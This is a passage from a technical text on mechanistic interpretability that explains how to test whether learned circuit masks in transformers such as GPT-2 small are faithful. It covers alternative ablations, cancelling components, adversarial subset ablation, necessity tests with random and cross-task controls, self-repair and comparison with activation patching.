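Controls with a known answer test a search method. The easiest way to test a particular mask is to keep it fixed and change what replaces the discarded components. Edge Pruning trains its GPT-2 masks with activations from corrupted prompts in place of the discarded edges. An experimenter can use average activations or zeros instead, then measure the finished mask's faithfulness again on the same prompts with the same metric.

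If mask training recovered a mechanism the model already uses, the circuit should still score well under a different ablation, while a mechanism that training assembled may not. But scores also change when nothing is wrong with the circuit, so we need to know how much they usually change.

### How far the score moves on a familiar circuit

The first systematic account comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices behind every faithfulness score:

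- the grain of the graph (layers, heads and MLPs, or single neurons)
- what to ablate (nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output)
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to ablate
- the direction (corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one)
- the set (the circuit itself or everything outside it)

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

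An experimenter can test whether a circuit is sufficient by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run or by restoring its components in a corrupted run. These tests aren't interchangeable. Restoring a component restores all its outgoing edges, as in source-level evaluation, so the second test can be more lenient for a circuit made of edges.

Miller and colleagues then varied how the hand-found IOI circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues had scored it by ablating nodes, leaving each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. They replaced ablated activations with averages over about seven prompts per template, each containing three different names. With this method, the circuit recovers 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

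| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
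| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The circuit is the same in every row. Wang and colleagues specify it as edges at particular token positions. The most troubling result came when Miller and colleagues tested it that way, using the combination closest to the original claim, and got a median score well over 100%.

The last row reflects only a difference in arithmetic. Suppose the intact model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the pruned model prefers it by 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.25, or 111%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 400%, gives 238%. The percentage can be enormous on prompts where the intact model is nearly undecided, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the prompts, which leaves out these extremes, covered a range of up to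 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

A modest score change under a new ablation is therefore weak evidence about a mask, especially if the experimenter also switched from nodes to edges or averaged over a different number of prompts. The test works best when only the replacement value changes.

### Edge Pruning's masks under three ablations

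Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on learned masks. They trained Edge Pruning on IOI with three seeds and 22 sparsity targets, and selected one mask per seed, with 256, 268 and 268 edges. Then they scored these masks and several other circuits under mean, resample and optimal ablation. They also included the docstring task, in which a four-layer transformer without MLPs has to continue a Python function's docstring with the name of the next argument.

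The score is the normalised margin defined earlier, on which an empty circuit scores 0 and the intact model 1.

| Task | Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI | ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI | Attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
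| Docstring | Found by hand | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring | ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring | ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring | Attribution patching | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

A score above 1 means that the pruned model's margin for the right answer is larger than the intact model's. If an empty circuit has an average margin of zero between the names, a score of 1.486 would correspond to an average margin of about 5.3, compared with 3.56 for the intact GPT-2 small. A score of 1.5 is as far from the intact model as a score of 0.5, but readers who assume that higher faithfulness is always better will mistake it for a success.

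Edge Pruning's near-perfect 1.002 is less impressive given how its masks were trained and selected. Zhang and colleagues used Bhaskar and colleagues' code, which trains GPT-2 masks with resampling. They then chose the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 under resampling on validation prompts. The 1.002 therefore shows that the search met its training objective and that the result carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

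The 0.971 under optimal ablation isn't fully independent either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new set of constants for each circuit to minimise the KL divergence from the intact model, the same quantity that Edge Pruning minimises. Fitting a constant for every head and MLP in GPT-2 small means training about 18,000 numbers, which can correct a good deal of miscalibration. Mean ablation is the only one of the three that played no part in training, selection or fitting, and the masks are furthest from the intact model under it.

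Noise may explain the overshoot. Under resampling, every discarded edge brings in activations from a prompt with other names, and these sometimes outweigh the evidence for the right answer. The pruned models disagree with the intact model on about 6% of the prompts that it gets right. To match the intact model's average despite this, the search may have favoured edges that push too strongly towards the right name. Replacing the other prompts' activations with averages removes the noise but leaves the extra push. Disagreement on the same prompts falls below 2%, as expected if this explanation is right, but that doesn't confirm it.

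On IOI, the hand-found circuit also scores best under the ablation its discoverers used. But the hand-found docstring circuit scores worst with resampled activations, the ablation researchers used to evaluate it. Replacing activations with averages gives higher scores than resampling for every IOI circuit, but for only two of the four docstring circuits.

The choice of ablation also changes which method looks best. Of the four IOI circuits, Edge Pruning's scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resampling. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn of such reversals, and their software reports several checks for each circuit instead of a single faithfulness score. But the circuits in the table differ greatly in size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the search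 method.

All of these scores are averages, and they conceal how often a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues measured separately.

### Circuits that work with everything else at zero

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), who introduced DiscoGP in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that patched-in activations are too lenient because they can still carry traces of the original input. They want a circuit to be a subgraph that does the task on its own, with every other edge or weight set to zero. They call this functional faithfulness and measure it by accuracy on the task.

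They prefer accuracy to the usual metrics because a few outliers can dominate an average logit difference, and because a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. DiscoGP trains on the answer the intact model chooses, even when that answer is wrong.

Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with ACDC, which finds circuits using patched activations. The tasks were grammatical agreement (choosing "themselves" or "herself"), IOI, and factual questions such as the capital of Canada. All the circuits keep between 2% and 3.2% of the edges. The scores are accuracies with everything outside the circuit set to zero.

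| Task | ACDC | DiscoGP, edges only | DiscoGP, edges and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| IOI | 51.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Factual questions | 0.1 | 96.6 | 98.5 |

With two names to choose from, 51.6% on IOI is close to guessing. This is a real failure, but the comparison favours DiscoGP because its masks were trained with zero ablation, while ACDC's circuits were found with a different ablation. Like Edge Pruning's 1.002 under resampling, DiscoGP's 100% was measured with the ablation used in training. An equivalent test of DiscoGP would run its circuits with patched activations.

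The version that also masks weights puts a switch on about 85 million individual weights and keeps 1.79% of them for IOI. By the earlier counting argument, the choice of which weights to keep can encode up to 11 million bits, compared with 3,000 for an Edge Pruning mask. Masks of this kind have turned random networks into good classifiers, so perfect accuracy in isolation is limited evidence that GPT-2 works this way. The edges-only version also reaches 100% with far fewer switches, which is stronger evidence.

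To support the claim that patching is lenient, Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each edge's activation before and after ablation. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On IOI the average was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resampling from a corrupted prompt, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. They conclude that patched edges may still pass on substantial information about the task.

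High similarity doesn't establish that the patched activation still carries the answer. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.996 still differ by about 9% of their length, and the information about which name repeats could lie entirely in that difference. Most of an activation may be the same for every sentence of this type. The figures show only that patching leaves this common part in place and zero ablation removes it.

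### What a failure under zero ablation means

ACDC's 51.6% could thus be explained either by the patched edges carrying information about the answer or by the kept components needing some constant input that only the patched edges supplied.

The need for a constant could arise if a component output 11 when one name repeats and 9 when the other does, and a later component subtracted 10 and used the remainder. Replacing the output with its average, 10, would leave a neutral remainder of 0. Replacing it with zero would leave −10, ten times as large as any remainder in normal operation. The later component might then behave in ways it never would in the intact model and spoil an answer that other components had computed correctly. This is the main objection to zero ablation, and Wang and colleagues raised it too.

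Replacing each discarded component with a constant that is the same on every prompt can separate the explanations, because such a constant can supply a fixed input without leaking the names in a particular sentence. Zhang and colleagues' optimal ablation does this. Under it, their ACDC circuit for IOI chose the right name on more than 99% of the prompts that the intact model gets right. This isn't the same circuit that Yu and colleagues tested, and the fitted constants may have helped it. Still, a circuit found by the same method can pick the right name without a leak. For IOI, missing constants are therefore the better explanation, and the 51.6% is weak evidence that ACDC chose the wrong components.

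Miller and colleagues make the general point with the compiled Tracr model that outputs the fraction of x tokens, whose program they could inspect. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and under resampling the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positional information, so the edge does belong when that ablation is used.

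Conmy and colleagues scored three search methods against the circuit needed under zero ablation, although the methods searched with resampling or an approximation to it. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and scored them against the circuit needed under resampling. All three, including one that trains a mask by gradient descent, then recovered it perfectly, so the earlier errors came from the choice of reference circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore had a good reason to use zero ablation on compiled models, since with resampling Edge Pruning could have been penalized for correctly dropping an edge.

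The ablation is therefore part of the task's definition. On IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros to find a circuit that includes the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and with averages to find only the mechanism that chooses between the names. DiscoGP's IOI circuit keeps every MLP and more of the lower-layer heads than ACDC's does, as we would expect if it has to supply general language processing that patched activations otherwise provide.

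A failure under a new ablation can be excused as a change of task only if the two ablations preserve different information. If every failure could be excused this way, no circuit could ever fail. Mean and resample ablation over the same set of prompts both preserve what those prompts have in common and remove what varies, so switching between them shouldn't change the task much. Zhang and colleagues drew both kinds of IOI replacement from prompts with the same template and three different names, so the jump from 1.002 to 1.486 is harder to excuse than a failure under zero ablation. Resampling adds misleading names, which may cause the jump. If so, the good match under resampling depends partly on noise that is absent from the intact model.

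### Discarded components that cancel

Every test so far replaces all the discarded components at once. A mask can pass any number of these tests and still leave out components with large effects if those effects cancel each other out.

Suppose four components add +2, +4, −4 and +1 to the margin of the right answer, for a total of 3. A mask keeps the first and last. The pruned model's margin is also 3, so the mask is perfectly faithful and half the size of the model. But the intact model depends heavily on both of the discarded components:

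| Ablated | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither discarded component | 3 |
| Both | 3 |
| Only the +4 | −1 |
| Only the −4 | 7 |

Changing the replacement value may not help. If the average outputs of the two components are +3 and −3, they cancel under mean ablation just as they do under zero ablation.

A short description can reasonably leave out the discarded pair if it is only used to predict the output, because the pair contributes nothing in total. But someone who relies on the mask to intervene on the model would expect to be able to edit or remove the +4 component safely, and the model would then give the wrong answer.

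Cancellation is also easy for a search to find. If forty components have effects that are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and sum to about zero, there are about a trillion ($2^{40}$) ways to choose which of them to discard, and roughly 5 billion of those change the total by less than 0.01. A size penalty favours the choices that discard the most. Real effects don't simply add up, since later components respond to earlier ones, but these interactions give the search more ways to balance errors against each other. Cancellation can occur in IOI because the name movers and negative name movers have opposing effects.

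### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

Experimenters can detect cancellation by ablating some of the discarded components and leaving the others running. If none of the discarded components matters, every combination of ablations should give the same output. Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, have made this their main criterion. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

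They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token. Its estimate, the causal importance $g$, runs from 0 (freely removable) to 1 (indispensable). During training, the procedure multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

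and compares the output with the intact model's by KL divergence. If $g=1$, then $m=1$ whatever the value of $r$, and the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g=0$, then $m=r$, so the subcomponent can be on, off or anywhere in between. At $g=0.3$, $m$ can take any value from 0.3 to 1. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every possible combination of $r$ values.

The formula carries over directly to circuit masks, with $g=1$ for kept components and $g=0$ for discarded ones. In the example with four components, the margin becomes

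$$2 + 4r_1 - 4r_2 + 1 = 3 + 4(r_1 - r_2)$$

Ordinary faithfulness tests compare only the intact model, $r_1=r_2=1$, with the pruned model, $r_1=r_2=0$. The margin is 3 in both. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random and independent, the margin differs from 3 by 1.33 on average, but the errors go in both directions, so the average margin is still 3. An experimenter who ablates random subsets therefore has to measure the error on each draw, because averaging the margins would hide the cancellation, as the ordinary tests do.

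With thousands of components, random draws rarely hit the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary, which adjusts the $r$ values by gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence. In the example, it would quickly reach $r_1=0$ and $r_2=1$, or the reverse, giving an error of 4. When they trained without the adversary and applied it afterward, it could find ablations that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

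They also chose this strict requirement because it rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. A decomposition could invent a separate part for each training prompt, built to reproduce the model's output on that prompt and marked as irrelevant on all the others. Switching off every irrelevant part would give the right output every time, but the decomposition would fail once parts made for other prompts could stay on, because they interfere. If a decomposition does pass, explanations of separate prompts can be combined, because the parts needed for one prompt still give the right output when the parts needed for another are also on.

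#### Why the adversary needs limits

If the adversary can choose any ablation, it can make a faithful decomposition fail. Bushnaq and colleagues describe networks that hold more circuits than neurons, with only a few circuits in use on any prompt. Each idle circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the score, with random signs. Together they usually add about 1 in either direction, which the model can tolerate. If the adversary switches off only the negative ones, the rest add about 50, which changes the output completely.

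They require the adversary to use the same $r$ values for every sequence in a batch. On another prompt the signs of the noise are different, so the 5,000 circuits the adversary left running add only about 0.7 in either direction. To do damage across the batch, it has to find a combination that matters on many prompts, as it could with the +4 and −4 components if they behave the same way throughout. During training, they save computation by having the adversary keep its $r$ values from one batch to the next and improve them by three steps each time, so it can't tune them to prompts it sees only once.

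Even with this limit, the paper's own decomposition passes only a mild version of the test. On average, it marks about 205 of roughly 10,000 active subcomponents as needed at each token, which leaves the adversary many others to manipulate. The results below are for batches of 128 sequences.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
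| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the ablated model is confidently wrong. Random ablation appears to do far less damage. It raises the model's cross-entropy loss on text only from 2.71 to 2.84, whereas switching off every subcomponent with an importance of zero raises it to 2.94.

There is no agreed threshold between these extremes. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. That is sensible for practical work, but it means a failure after many steps can't by itself show that a decomposition is wrong. Comparing masks of the same size is more informative. If one survives 20 steps and another fails after five, the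 first is the better candidate for a real mechanism.

#### Applying the test to circuit masks

Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that ordinary learned masks would survive adversarial ablation, because the training procedures use the mask itself as the ablation and don't sample other combinations. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits how Edge Pruning works. Its noisy switches produce partial ablations early in training, before most edges have been either kept or discarded. Near the end, the switches of discarded edges are almost always at exactly 0, so the loss depends almost entirely on the case where all of them are off together.

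The test would be simple to run on a finished mask. If a mask over GPT-2 small's heads keeps 26, the experimenter gives each of the 118 discarded heads an $r$ value, blends its normal output with its replacement in that proportion, and records the KL divergence. The experimenter does this first with a few thousand random draws of the $r$ values, then with values chosen by an adversary that has to use the same ones on every prompt. Circuit masks act on activations, so the experimenter still has to choose a replacement value. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this choice by ablating parts of the weights.

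The test can also miss mistakes when components are redundant, as in the hypothetical mask from earlier that keeps the backup name movers and discards the name movers. If an adversary switched off only the three name movers, the backups would take over and the output would barely change, even though the intact model normally relies on the name movers.

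## Removing the kept components from the intact model

A necessity test is the reverse of running the pruned model. The experimenter ablates only the kept components, leaves the discarded ones running, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. A mask that kept GPT-2 small's backup name movers and discarded the name movers should fail this test, because the name movers would still copy the name.

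### Procedure and controls

The test takes four steps:

1. Run the intact model on held-out prompts and record its accuracy or average margin.
2. Run it on the same prompts with only the kept components ablated.
3. Repeat step 2 with random sets of other components in place of the kept ones. Each set has as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the mask kept.
4. Compare the drops.

Step 3 is there because removing any tenth of a network does some harm. The random sets have to match in type as well as size, since one MLP block in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many weights as one attention head. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn the comparison into a score:

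$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 75% with a random set of components removed, and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Comparing the circuit's removal with the intact model alone would give (90 − 30)/90 ≈ 0.67.

An ordinary mask loss doesn't optimise necessity, because it scores the kept components with the rest ablated and never tests removing them from the intact model. A mask can therefore be perfectly faithful but have no necessity, as when it keeps either pair of neurons in the four-neuron XOR network.

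This test isn't independent for DiscoGP's masks, because the loss already pushes the complement towards guessing. If every task depends on some early MLP block, a mask can also satisfy such a loss term just by keeping that block, since the complement then fails at every task, including the one being studied. Random controls might not reveal this, but removing the circuit and testing the model on other tasks would.

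### Circuit probing: a mask that never sees the model's answers

Circuit probing trains a mask on an objective that has almost nothing in common with the later test. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) start with a guess about a quantity the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They train a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block so that the block's output sorts prompts by that quantity. The loss pulls the outputs for two plural subjects towards the same direction, pushes those for a singular and a plural subject apart, and penalises larger masks. It doesn't use the model's predictions. They then remove the kept neurons from the whole model and check whether it still correctly makes the predictions that should depend on the quantity.

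They tested GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are") and reflexive pronouns ("the consultants injured themselves"). The model passed a prompt if it scored the form that agreed with the subject higher than the one that didn't. As controls, they removed five random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit.

In most attention layers, the mask found neurons that sorted the prompts correctly by number. But the clearest damage came from layer 6, where removing the kept neurons substantially reduced agreement on both tasks while removing the random sets did no harm. The other blocks showed this pattern less strongly. So a mask can meet its objective in layer after layer, while the test on behaviour picks out one of them. (Some of the other layers may matter more than they seem to, since removing the number information from one layer can leave copies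 elsewhere.)

With only five random controls, removing a set no more important than they are would still hurt performance most one time in six, and GPT-2 small has 24 blocks to search. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the effect was large and the same layer stood out for both tasks. In GPT-2 medium, the result for pronouns largely held up, but Lepori and colleagues found no circuit for subject–verb agreement. They accept that their method can give evidence that a model computes something but can't yet show that it doesn't.

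They also trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks. Both need the remainder of $a$ divided by 29. Task 1 also needs a remainder of $b$, and task 2 a remainder of $c$. The table gives the model's accuracy after each circuit is removed.

| Variable | Task used to train the mask | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, needed by both | 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| $a$, needed by both | 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
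| $b$, needed by task 1 | 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| $c$, needed by task 2 | 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The ablation mainly harms the task that needs the variable, but it also harms the task that doesn't. The set-up was also favourable, because Lepori and colleagues first compared the circuits for $b$ and $c$, found that they differed in only one weight matrix, and removed only the circuit weights in that matrix.

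Another of Lepori and colleagues' models computes $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, so it has no use for $b^2$. As expected, a mask trained to isolate $b^2$ failed, identifying its value 54.9% of the time when chance was 50%. Yet removing the neurons the mask kept destroyed the model's performance, just as removing those for $a^2$ did. Lepori and colleagues reply that once a mask has failed to isolate $b^2$, nobody can predict what removing its neurons will do. That is fair, and their method includes a separate accuracy score to catch such cases, but an IOI mask has no such score. A large drop in performance after removing an IOI mask's components shows that they matter to the model, but does not show whether they matter for the reason the experimenter has in mind.

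### Which random circuits to compare with

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests with adjustable difficulty and applies them to six known circuits. Two are the compiled Tracr programs. Researchers found the other four by hand: IOI, docstring, greater-than (continuing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73) and induction (continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley").

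Their strict necessity test is called independence. After the circuit is removed, the model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score on that prompt. They measure the relation with a statistic that also detects non-linear dependence, then shuffle which scores are paired to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

The test is very demanding, because a circuit can fail it even when removing the circuit eliminates most of the model's margin. Suppose the margins on three prompts are 2, 4 and 6 in the intact model, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without the circuit. The model has lost 95% of its margin, but the two sets of scores are still perfectly related. But passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test detects no relation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test misses a real one.

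Their milder test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the real circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. They built 100 random circuits by joining random paths from the input to the output, using either only edges outside the real circuit or edges from the whole model. To pass at a 5% significance level, the real circuit must do more damage than at least 96 of the 100.

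| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Partial necessity, edges outside the circuit | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, whole model | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The last two rows test the circuit in isolation. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the intact model each outscore the other on roughly half the prompts. Minimality requires every edge to matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of IOI's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits did better in a similar comparison for sufficiency, where they were more faithful than random circuits containing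 90% of the model.

Every hand-found circuit beats random circuits drawn from outside it, which suggests that this is an easy test. A mask would pass it even more easily, since the search discarded those outside edges because removing them changed the output little. Random circuits drawn from the whole model are harder to beat because they can include some of the real circuit's edges. Lepori and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, drew their random controls from outside the circuit.

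The size of the damage is hard to interpret because, with replacements from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit hurt performance more than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing every activation gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations leaves a mixture of two prompts, which may move the output further from the original answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted-prompt replacements.

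### Another task's circuit as the control

Removing a component can harm a task more than removing any random control does and still reveal little about that task, because every other task may need the component too. Li and Subramani therefore also compared each task's circuit with those of other tasks. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Their five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

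Their circuits came from attribution rather than masks. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used gradients to estimate how much patching each component would change the answer. A task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They did this with two methods (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching) and at two levels of detail (whole heads and MLP blocks, and single MLP neurons). They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

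Consistency here is the share of one prompt's list that the task's circuit covers. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Circuits | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, edge attribution | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
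| Neurons, edge attribution | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. The 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, compared with −1.0 to 1.1 points in the other three models. When the removed components were replaced with averages instead of zeros, the two component gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points, so zero ablation doesn't explain the result.

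The main reason is that the circuits overlap. Under edge attribution, the circuits of two different tasks have an average IoU of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are heads, one of which attends mostly to the start-of-text marker on every task. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This worked as hoped for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. For the remaining circuits, the removal hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

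The overlap also casts doubt on the measured necessity of 0.56. Under edge attribution, every component circuit contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28. No set drawn from the remaining components can contain as many, so part of the 0.56 probably reflects the general damage from removing MLP blocks. The other tasks' circuits are a fairer control because their make-up is more similar, and the effect almost vanishes when they are used for comparison.

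Neuron circuits are far more specific, but hardly any neurons recur from prompt to prompt. On IOI, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani's follow-up on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They used latents, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. Removing the 256 latents common to most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top latents cut the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, a more than 160,000-fold drop in probability. They conclude that the common latents encode the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between prompts. If so, a single mask for the whole task could fail a necessity test at this level of detail even though the model has a mechanism on every prompt.

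The figures don't carry over to masks, because attribution scores components one at a time, while the components in a mask have to work together under a size penalty. The choice of method matters, since the two attribution methods' component circuits for the same task have an IoU of 0.23, lower than the IoU between one method's circuits for two different tasks. But the test requires only a list of components, so anyone with masks for several tasks can run it.

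We expect masks trained with corrupted prompts to be more specific than masks trained with zeros, which have to keep more of the model's general-purpose components. Edge masks may also be more specific than these circuits, because two tasks can use the same MLP block through different edges.

### When later components compensate

A small drop in performance is also ambiguous. A mask that kept the name movers would fail a necessity test because the backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed, and a mask that kept only the backups would fail it too.

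Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair and usually picture it as a reserve that switches on after damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it is also present in the intact model. On this account, some later components constantly oppose an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal removes the opposition. For example, if an early component adds 4 to the margin, a later one responds by subtracting 2, and the rest of the model adds 1, the margin is 3. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the margin falls to 1, a drop of only 2 even though the early component was adding 4.

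To test this, they vary the early signal gradually. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false statement. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint. They set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the activation is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has its value from the partner prompt. Every standard ablation gives some dose, but the experimenter doesn't control which. If $a = 5$ and $a' = 1$, replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −1.5, which pushes towards the wrong answer harder than the partner prompt's value would. If $a = 1$ and $a' = -1$, replacing it with zero gives a dose of 0.

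At each dose they measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer. They find that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution at the neutral dose, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the early signal. With $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the early signal is reversed. The component opposes the early signal in both cases, although the change in its contribution would look like compensation to an observer.

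Of the 81 later directions tested in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, all seven as counterweights.

That is good evidence that opposition exists before any ablation, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single cause. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may not generalize. The line also holds only between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can fall outside that range.

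Removing the kept components at several doses, including the neutral one, is a better test of a mask than using only the dose that results from replacing them with zeros or averages. If the model still gives the answer at the neutral dose, the experimenter can look for discarded components whose contribution has risen and ablate those too.

### Reading the outcome

| Removing the kept components | Further result | Bearing on the mask |
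|---|---|---|
| Destroys the behaviour | Matched random sets and other tasks' circuits do much less damage | Counts for it |
| Destroys the behaviour | Other tasks' circuits do as much damage | Ambiguous: the model needs the components, perhaps for general processing |
| Destroys the behaviour | Matched random sets do as much damage | No evidence either way |
| Changes little | The behaviour fails once compensating components go too | Ambiguous: the kept components may be the usual route or a backup |
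| Changes little | No other component's contribution changes | Counts against it |

If the loss had no term for the complement, the first row is strong evidence that the mask wasn't assembled from parts the model doesn't normally use. But this evidence applies only to the kept set as a whole. If one of 26 heads is essential and the other 25 do nothing, removing all 26 will still destroy the behaviour.

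## Comparing the mask with activation and path patching, component by component

To see which of the kept components the model relies on, an experimenter can patch each component of the intact model separately, then check whether the components with large effects are the ones the mask kept. Removing all the kept components at once can't separate their effects. Mask training scores whole sets of components, so it never measures these individual effects either.

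### Scoring and ranking

1. Choose pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. Noise each component in turn and record the change in the metric. Then do the same with denoising.
3. Rank the components by their average effect and take the top of the ranking as the reference set $R$. A hand-found circuit can serve as $R$ instead.
4. Compare $R$ with the set $C$ of components the mask kept:

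$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}$$

If a mask keeps 20 of GPT-2 small's heads and 15 of them are in the 26-head IOI circuit, its precision is 75% and its recall 58%. Twenty heads picked at random would share 3.6 heads with the circuit on average, for a precision of 18%. Recall rises with mask size, reaching 100% when the mask keeps every head, so comparing masks of many sizes is fairer than relying on one.

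Low recall doesn't always mean the search made a mistake. In one run on IOI, Conmy and colleagues' ACDC search returned nine heads. All nine are in the hand-found circuit, so precision is 100%. Recall is only 35%, but those nine heads are enough to do the task.

### Why correct methods disagree

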